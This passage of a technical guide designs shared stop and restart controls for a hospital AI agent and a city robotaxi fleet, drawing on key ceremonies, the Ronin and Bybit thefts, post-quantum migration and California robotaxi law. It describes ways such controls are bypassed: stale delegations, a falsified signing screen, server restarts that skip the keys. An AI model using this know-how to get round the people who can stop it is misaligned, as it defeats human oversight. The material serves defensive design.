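The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. According to BTW Media, activating a module normally takes the credentials of three of seven "Crypto Officers", who come from the wider internet community. Different people control physical access to the room and operate the equipment. Each module contains the whole key, and the officers' credentials only activate the module, so this is not a threshold signature.

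ICANN uses the key at about four ceremonies a year. A month or two before each one, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signing for the next quarter (CircleID, 2023). Staff from both organisations attend, along with community representatives and outside auditors. At the ceremony on 12 August in El Segundo, California, participants were to sign for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old modules (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). ICANN broadcast the event live, published audit footage and had reserved the next day in case something went wrong. The previous ceremony took place at a second site in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026).

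The hospital can borrow most of the procedure, though it doesn't need a broadcast. Each holder should generate its key inside its own module while someone from another holder watches. The holder then brings the public key to the gate in person, and the witness checks that the gate has stored the right one. If the holders choose a threshold signature instead, they should generate the shares jointly, so that no single computer ever holds the whole key.

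Witnesses are useful only if they can catch a mistake. BTW Media warns that solemn language and restricted rooms can inspire confidence even when one person still has all the authority. The hospital should give each witness a script and have them write down every departure from it, and it should expect some. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the 57th ceremony as the first without an exception to the script in the officer's two years in the role.

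Separate sites protect the keys from fire and burglary, but a flaw in one supplier's modules could expose keys at every site. ICANN (2026) cites a study that stressed the importance of diversity in the root's modules. If three votes restart the hospital's agent, no supplier should provide modules to three or more holders, so five holders need at least three suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's product could still give an attacker the two votes needed for a full shutdown, but the hospital might accept that risk because a shutdown is easier to reverse.

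### Replacing shares and holders

A group that shares one key can change its shares without changing the key. In the example, the holders add a second random line that has height 0 at x = 0, such as 5x. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, and the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the hospital's old share, 10, and later the developer's new one, 1, would calculate 8 instead of 7. To find the secret, the thief would have to steal two shares between one change and the next.

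A refresh works only if the holders delete their old shares, because those shares can still be combined to rebuild the key. To remove a holder, the others can refresh their shares and leave that person out. But if two shares are enough to rebuild the key, a former holder needs to find only one undeleted old share to combine with their own. If someone leaves on bad terms, the remaining holders should create a new key.

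Removing a holder is simpler with separate signatures, because the gate only has to delete one public key. The hospital has to control who can order the deletion. A holder who loses a laptop should be able to suspend its own key immediately, but removing someone else's key should require three votes, because otherwise an attacker could remove the holders who would object to a restart.

If one of the five keys is lost, the other holders can approve a replacement, but if three are lost, nobody can restart the agent. Sealed backups at other sites would solve that. Recovery should never be easier than ordinary use, because if one administrator can issue three new keys after a telephone call, the hospital really has a 1-of-1 rule.

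### Ronin: five keys and one company

In March 2022, thieves took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge released money only if five of nine validators, the computers that approve transfers, signed the withdrawal.

Sky Mavis, the game's developer, controlled four of the nine keys, according to its post-mortem on Ronin, *Back to Building*. An attacker tricked one of the company's employees, then moved through its systems and obtained all four. The fifth key belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf because the company was struggling with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

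The rule required five keys, but the attacker only had to break into one company. The same mistake would occur at the hospital if the developer let the hospital's technicians cast the developer's vote during a busy winter and then forgot to revoke that permission. Any such permission should expire automatically. The hospital should also count the number of organisations an attacker must break into, rather than the number of keys.

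The theft also went unnoticed for six days because Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reported that the company discovered it after a user couldn't withdraw money. The gate should therefore notify all five holders of every order it carries out, including holders who didn't sign. A developer notified of a restart it supposedly approved can raise the alarm within minutes.

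Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight of nine validators, which meant that a withdrawal would be blocked if any two were missing. It also planned to add many more validators, but these would help only if other organisations controlled them.

### Bybit: three signers and one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit's wallet required three signatures, according to the security company NCC Group. *Communications of the ACM* reports that the thieves altered the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, the software the signers used to approve transactions. The thieves therefore did not need to steal the signers' keys.

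The signers thought they were making a routine transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that the screen had shown everyone the correct address, according to CertiK, another security firm. The signers had actually approved a change to the program that controlled the wallet, and the new program let the attackers empty it.

The attackers had reached the interface through the laptop of a developer at Safe, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The breach doesn't fully explain why the signers' hardware devices failed to protect them. In The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, asked whether it was "blind signing", which means approving data that the device can't show in readable form. Check Point Research points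 out that the attackers exploited no flaw in the wallet's program. The quorum worked as written, but because all three signers relied on the same false screen, they gave Bybit little more protection than a single signer would have.

The hospital's holders would be in the same position if they all approved orders through one app. An attacker who altered the app could show them "extend the limit by an hour" while they signed "restart with full access".

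Each holder should check an order on a device that runs different software from the app that proposed it. The device should translate the exact data it is about to sign into plain words, such as "Restart bed agent, proposals only, until 14:00". This is feasible because the hospital needs only a short list of orders. The gate should reject anything outside that list. Changes to the gate's own program should go through a separate procedure, so that nobody can disguise such a change as a routine order.

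Before a restart, the gate can also send its own description of the order to every holder and wait five minutes for an objection. It should not wait before a stop, even though an attacker might trick someone into signing a needless one-hour limit, because five minutes is a long time to leave a dangerous agent assigning beds.

### Making the algorithm replaceable

Splitting a private key protects it from theft, but not from a mathematical weakness in the signature algorithm. Such a weakness may let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one, or forge a signature, without approaching any of the holders.

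Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

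Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of sensitive government systems to hurry. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, on which many current signatures depend, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. His evidence is that the agency's list of algorithms to look for includes those curves but not RSA or a larger curve. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives.

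The question matters especially for threshold signatures. The list also includes EdDSA and pairing-based signatures, whose keys are relatively easy to split among holders. If Valsorda is right, an organisation that adopted one of these schemes may have to replace it before a post-quantum version is ready.

The hospital also cannot assume that ML-DSA will stay secure forever. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. In late November, Anthropic showed that a quantum computer could attack some problems related to ML-DSA more efficiently than cryptographers had believed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, finds that the new method needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks,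 which are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the method does not break the standards.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. NIST calls the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations "crypto agility". In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the NSA, in its advisory, treated being able to replace algorithms as no less important than their strength.

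Each of the hospital's holders could have two keys, one for ML-DSA and one for SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on different mathematics. The gate would require both signatures for a restart, so an attacker would have to break both algorithms. It could accept either signature for the one-hour limit, because a technical fault in one algorithm shouldn't prevent an urgent stop. SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to produce, but that hardly matters for a few orders a year.

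Replacing a key means removing the old one as well as adding a new one, because, as Hurst points out, a computer remains exposed for as long as it trusts the old key. For the domain name root, this process can take years. ICANN published a new root key in January 2025, and the timetable that DNS-OARC gives had it start signing in October 2026 and the old key revoked in January 2027. CircleID found that about 3.5% of the systems reporting their trusted keys still kept one from 2010, which ICANN had revoked years before.

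The hospital has only one gate, so it could finish in an afternoon if it bought the right equipment. Hurst advises buyers to ask how they can change the algorithm a device uses to check its built-in software. They should find out before signing the contract whether the change would require replacing the circuit board. The hospital should also require three votes to change the gate's list of accepted algorithms, because anyone who could add a broken algorithm could then forge every other order.

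### What splitting leaves exposed

Splitting a key does not protect its holders from personal threats, or from a supplier or government that can reach several of them at once. A government could order the holders' software supplier to change what appears on their screens.

A quorum also takes time to assemble. The root's officers travel to ceremonies planned months ahead, and in February 2020 a safe that would not open delayed one by several days. The delay did little harm because ICANN's ceremonies produce signatures for the following quarter. Similarly, a holder at the hospital who is about to board a plane could leave a deputy a signed stop order valid only for that day. Anyone who stole the order could use that holder's vote, so a holder should never leave a signed restart order.

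The most serious gap is any control that bypasses the keys, such as the cloud company's power to restart the agent's server or a technician's password that can give the agent new credentials. An attacker will prefer those routes to collecting three signatures. The hospital should have the gate issue short-lived credentials that the agent needs for every booking, so that a server started by other means cannot make bookings. It should then have a technician try to restart the agent without any holder's key, and close every route that works.

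## Applying and testing the arrangement on a city robotaxi fleet

The hospital's agent has one gate and a handful of holders, but with driverless taxis, the people who may need to stop the system include firefighters in the road, and a car that stops in the wrong place can block their fire engine. Suppose a Californian city has 1,000 of these cars. One company developed the driving software and another operates the fleet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the fleet, and the city's emergency services encounter the cars on the street. The fleet and its figures are illustrative, but the size is realistic. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June 2026 recall by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after some of its cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites.

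### The rules in California

Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let local officials redirect driverless cars. Under the text published by FindLaw, a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" naming a place that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, so one boxed in by fire engines could stay much longer.

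The company must also answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Each car needs a voice link that reaches such a person within the same time. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it and be trained to use it. A company that ignores a geofence risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

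AB 1777 sets no maximum area for a geofence and no procedure for checking who sent it. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands", but those terms arguably don't cover a telephone call asking staff to clear a street.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) shows how a company might handle such a call. The caller gives a name, agency, badge number, location and reason. Tesla then keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, unless the caller asks for a different period. An impostor could read a name and badge number off an officer's uniform. Before Tesla lets an officer drive a car, the officer must also be in uniform and ready to show a badge to the car's camera. An impostor would therefore have to turn up in person and would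 gain control of only one vehicle.

When an official gives notice that they want to send geofencing messages, the law gives the company 30 business days to supply whatever the official needs to begin. The company could use that time to fix the telephone problem by registering the official's device and signing key. It probably can't refuse an unsigned request from a real firefighter, though, so it should clear a small area at once, call the city's dispatch centre on a number it already has, and cancel the order if the centre knows nothing about it.

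The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that when cars from the company Cruise froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead. Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to order such a cut, shrink the area or hours of service, or require a person in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company can then demand a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

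### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

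Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, according to data that The Voice of San Francisco reports the company filed with the state's utilities commission. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars may have stopped more than once. It also says that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

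Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one hold lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of stuck cars for three hours. Waymo eventually paused service, told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble.

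A rough calculation shows how a queue for remote help can halt much of a fleet. Suppose 20 remote assistants serve the illustrative city's 1,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car asks for help about once an hour, which the assistants can easily handle. In a blackout, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The assistants can then answer each car only once every 25 minutes on average, so it drives for six minutes and stands still for 19. At any moment about 760 cars are stationary, although none has broken down and nobody has ordered a stop.

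Keeping up would take at least 77 assistants, and few companies will pay that many people to be on standby for a blackout. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they request help less often. The operator should also have the gate stop new trips automatically once, say, 20 cars have waited more than two minutes, and cars should wait at the kerb wherever they can.

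A halt can also trap people. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Nobody had publicly explained the failure when the article appeared. A robotaxi's safe state therefore has to give passengers a safe way out.

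After fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock's (2026) *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes how some ran out of battery while idling and then blocked the road themselves. The operator can't assume that cars will start again after an eight-hour halt, so it should send those with little charge to a depot first and have tow trucks ready for the rest.

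An attacker may not need an override to jam a street. Fortune (2026) describes a prankster who got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. A false geofence could worsen such a jam by pushing cars out of the neighbouring streets. The gate should limit how many cars it sends to any one block, whether the instruction comes from a customer or the fire department.

### Counting people and devices

The city is one holder on an organisation chart, but suppose 200 of its dispatchers, police officers and firefighters have credentials for sending orders. If each credential has a 0.1% chance of capture in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker captures at least one is

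1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A designer who counted the city as one holder with a 0.1% risk would underestimate the total risk by a factor of about 180. Devices also count as holders, so 50 shared tablets that stay logged in, each with the same 0.1% risk, would raise the total risk to 22%.

The operator needs the same count. California requires every remote assistant to be able to immobilise a car, so each one is an override holder in practice. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* reports that Waymo's remote assistants include people in the Philippines, and the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for such work. An inventory that lists only the company's Californian staff would therefore be incomplete, though working abroad doesn't make an assistant less trustworthy.

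The 18% risk matters much less if each credential can halt only a few cars for a short time. A false order that halts 20 cars for two hours removes 40 vehicle-hours of service, while one that halts all 1,000 cars for eight hours removes 8,000. Multiplying each by 18% gives an expected yearly loss of about 7 vehicle-hours for the limited order and about 1,450 for the fleet-wide one.

Cutting the number of credentials from 200 to 40 helps less. The yearly chance of a capture falls to about 4%, but the expected loss from fleet-wide orders is still more than 300 vehicle-hours, and 160 people would no longer be able to clear a street in an emergency. The city should therefore limit what each credential can do before it takes credentials away.

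A thief could get around the limit by sending 50 small orders that together cover the whole fleet. The gate should therefore accept only one active order per credential and require a supervisor to approve a second on the same day. Counting vehicle-hours also doesn't account for where the cars are. One taxi blocking the doors of a fire station can do more harm than 1,000 parked in a depot, so the gate should never choose a parking place near a fire station, hospital entrance or railway crossing.

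The security of a voting rule also depends on how many people can cast each holder's vote. Suppose stopping the whole fleet takes votes from two of the four holders, but any of the city's 200 staff can cast its vote and any of 60 remote assistants can cast the operator's. An attacker would have about a 1% chance each year of capturing both votes. If each holder instead lets only five named officers vote, the chance of capturing any two holders' votes is about 0.015% a year.

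### Dividing the powers

The table applies the hospital's rule that stopping needs fewer votes than restarting. The city's limits, the one-hour limits and the votes are illustrative, but the DMV's powers come from its regulations.

| Holder | What it can do alone | Scope | Expiry | Role in a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop cars with a faulty software version from taking new passengers | Every car with that version | One hour | Fixes the software; one vote |
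| Operator | Hold or move a car; stop new trips | One car for an assistant; the fleet for the duty manager | When the assistant releases the car; one hour for new trips | Carries out the restart; one vote |
| State regulator | Restrict or suspend the permit | Fleet size, area, hours or the whole fleet | When the DMV is satisfied | Must lift its own order; one vote |
| City emergency services | Keep cars out of an area; direct a car at the scene | 20 cars, or 300 if the city's duty officer approves | Two hours, unless an official extends it | None for a closed area; one vote after a fleet-wide stop |

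One holder can stop new trips for up to an hour, which is fairly safe because passengers already on board still reach their destinations. Any two holders can extend that limit or park the whole fleet, and three must agree to restart it. The operator's managers can always keep their cars in the depot for longer, so the one-hour limit restricts only what a thief could do with the duty manager's login.

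The DMV can lawfully suspend the whole fleet by itself, whatever the voting rule. The operator should confirm such an order by calling the department on a known number before parking 1,000 cars. A forger would probably claim an imminent hazard to discourage that call, so the DMV should have someone available to answer at night.

AB 1777 doesn't include the 20-car limit, so the operator can't impose it on the city, but the city can agree in writing to restrict its own staff. The agreement should also specify whether the developer or the operator answers the emergency line, because California places that duty on the "manufacturer". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that federal law may override the state's requirement for a voice link in each car, which is another reason for the agreement to require one.

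The city's geofences should expire automatically because the danger usually comes from a fire or a crash, not from the cars. The California DMV's first draft would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it gave clearance. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that this would burden busy dispatchers, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records the change to a fixed period that officials can extend. Tesla's plan also lets a caller extend a geofence "until further notice". The illustrative fleet should not offer that option, because an attacker would choose it.

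### Six drills

The pass marks below are illustrative, except for the 30-second limit on answering calls.

| Drill | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Replay an old signed order, email an unsigned one, and telephone with a real officer's name and badge number | No car obeys the replay or the email. The call moves at most 20 cars, and the operator cancels it within five minutes |
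| Genuine order beyond its scope | Have a dispatcher order 300 cars out of an area | The gate moves only the nearest 20 until the city's duty officer approves or rejects the rest, within 90 seconds |
| Unreachable holder | Have the operator's duty manager ignore every call while 300 simulated cars ask for help and dispatchers ring 31 times in an hour | Two other holders park the fleet within five minutes, and each dispatcher reaches a person within 30 seconds |
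| Coerced holder | Have an actor order the duty manager to keep the fleet running during a serious alarm | Another holder learns of it within a minute, and two holders can park the fleet without the manager |
| Network loss | Cut the data link to 20 empty cars at night | Every car leaves the traffic lane within three minutes, and none sets off again before it receives all current orders |
| Restart | Have two holders vote to restart the fleet, then add a third | No car moves on two votes. On three, 50 cars run for half an hour before any others start |

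The 90 seconds in the second drill leave the operator 30 seconds to instruct its fleet within the two-minute legal limit. If the duty officer often takes longer, the city should name more duty officers or raise the 20-car limit.

The coercion drill can't reproduce real fear, so it mostly tests whether the alarm reaches someone else. The testers should also try the opposite case, in which the actor demands a stop. A manager who gives in should be able to do nothing worse than interrupt new trips for an hour. Staff should know the month of the drill but not the day.

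A single successful test is weak evidence that the gate works. If one forged order in ten got past it, the gate would still have about a 4% chance of rejecting 30 in a row. Ruling out a flaw that lets through one in a hundred, with similar confidence, takes about 300 attempts. A program can send 300 forged messages overnight, but nobody can place 300 convincing telephone calls, so the city will know less about how well people resist deception than about how well the gate blocks forged orders.

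Testers should send ordinary orders through the same channels used for real ones, limited to a test area and a few empty cars. This is safer than giving the gate a "drill" setting that makes it ignore an order, because an attacker could use that setting to cancel a genuine stop.

Cutting the link to 20 cars also shows little about what would happen if the whole network failed. Tesla's robotaxis try to pull over at the nearest safe place when they lose their connection. That is sensible for one car, but if an earthquake brought down the mobile network, 1,000 cars might try to pull over at the same moment. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The operator can simulate an earthquake using every car's real position at rush hour,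 and should pass only if no car blocks a fire station, a hospital or a railway line.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so a company restarting its fleet after a real halt may need to move particular cars first. The restart drill should therefore begin with six cars deliberately placed to block one another in a closed car park. The operator passes if it clears the jam without sending anyone to drive the cars.

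Firefighters should take part as well. SFMTA (2025) described a crash at which five or six driverless cars had lined up near an overturned vehicle. Firefighters couldn't quickly tell whether the cars would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. The DMV had dropped a proposed requirement for an indicator readable from outside the car. The operator can still provide one, and testers should check that a firefighter who has never seen the car understands it from ten metres away.

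### What to log

For every order, the gate should log the exact message, the person and device that sent it, the area and duration, when the operator received it, and when each car carried it out. The gate should also log refused orders, because they may be the first sign of an attack, as well as decisions to keep running after a serious alarm and the reasons holders give for voting against a restart. The log needs to include the cars' positions but not the passengers' names.

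The gate should send the original records to all four holders as events happen, and each holder should keep its own copy, so that no company can withhold part of the record. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that it had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

Official reports will miss some of what the city needs to know. Companies must now report "immobilizations" every quarter, but the California State Assembly explains that the term covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive. It would probably include the 63 retrievals during the blackout but not most of the 1,593 stoppages. SFMTA also complained that the draft rules required no data on whether companies answer emergency calls in time. It proposed monthly figures for calls answered within 30 seconds, within one minute, within two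 minutes, and after longer waits. The city can collect these from its own telephone system without asking the companies.

### Suspending a suspect holder

If a dispatcher's credential is used to send three geofences in ten minutes for streets where nothing is happening, a supervisor should suspend it immediately and leave the other 199 credentials active. The dispatcher can still request a genuine stop by telephoning the operator, which would clear a small area and call the centre back.

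If the whole dispatch centre looks compromised, a majority of the other three holders should be able to suspend the city's vote for 24 hours. Field crews should keep the power to stop a car in front of them. The gate should still require two votes to park the fleet and three to restart it. If a suspension lowered those numbers, an attacker could frame an honest holder to make a restart easier.

Suspending a holder makes an emergency stop less reliable. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency, the chance of failing to find the two votes needed for a stop rises from about 0.4% with four holders to 2.8% with three. The chance of failing to find the three votes needed for a restart rises from 5% to 27%. The city should therefore have replacement officers ready with their own keys, so that it can vote again within a day. If a second holder comes under suspicion, the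 remaining two should park the fleet until the city or the other suspect holder has new credentials.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

People who go around the official channel have usually found that it doesn't work. The mayor's texts during the blackout were a warning that the official channel might not be working. They were also a security problem, because anyone who stole his phone could have sent similar requests. The city should count every request that reaches the operator through a private number and find out why the sender didn't use the emergency line.

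Police officers may also improvise ways to stop the cars. SFMTA reports that during escorts for dignitaries, officers had to block each driverless car with a motorcycle to keep it still, because the cars did not reliably recognise their signals. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. If officers start carrying cones for this purpose, the operator should treat that as a failed drill.

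Other signs appear in the records. Active credentials should match the staff list, and an extra one may belong to someone who left months ago. If officials keep extending geofences, the two-hour limit may be too short, or someone may be renewing them without reviewing them. If the city's log shows 40 blocked streets on a night when the operator's shows 10, the holders should find out why the other 30 are missing from the operator's log before they allow the fleet to grow.
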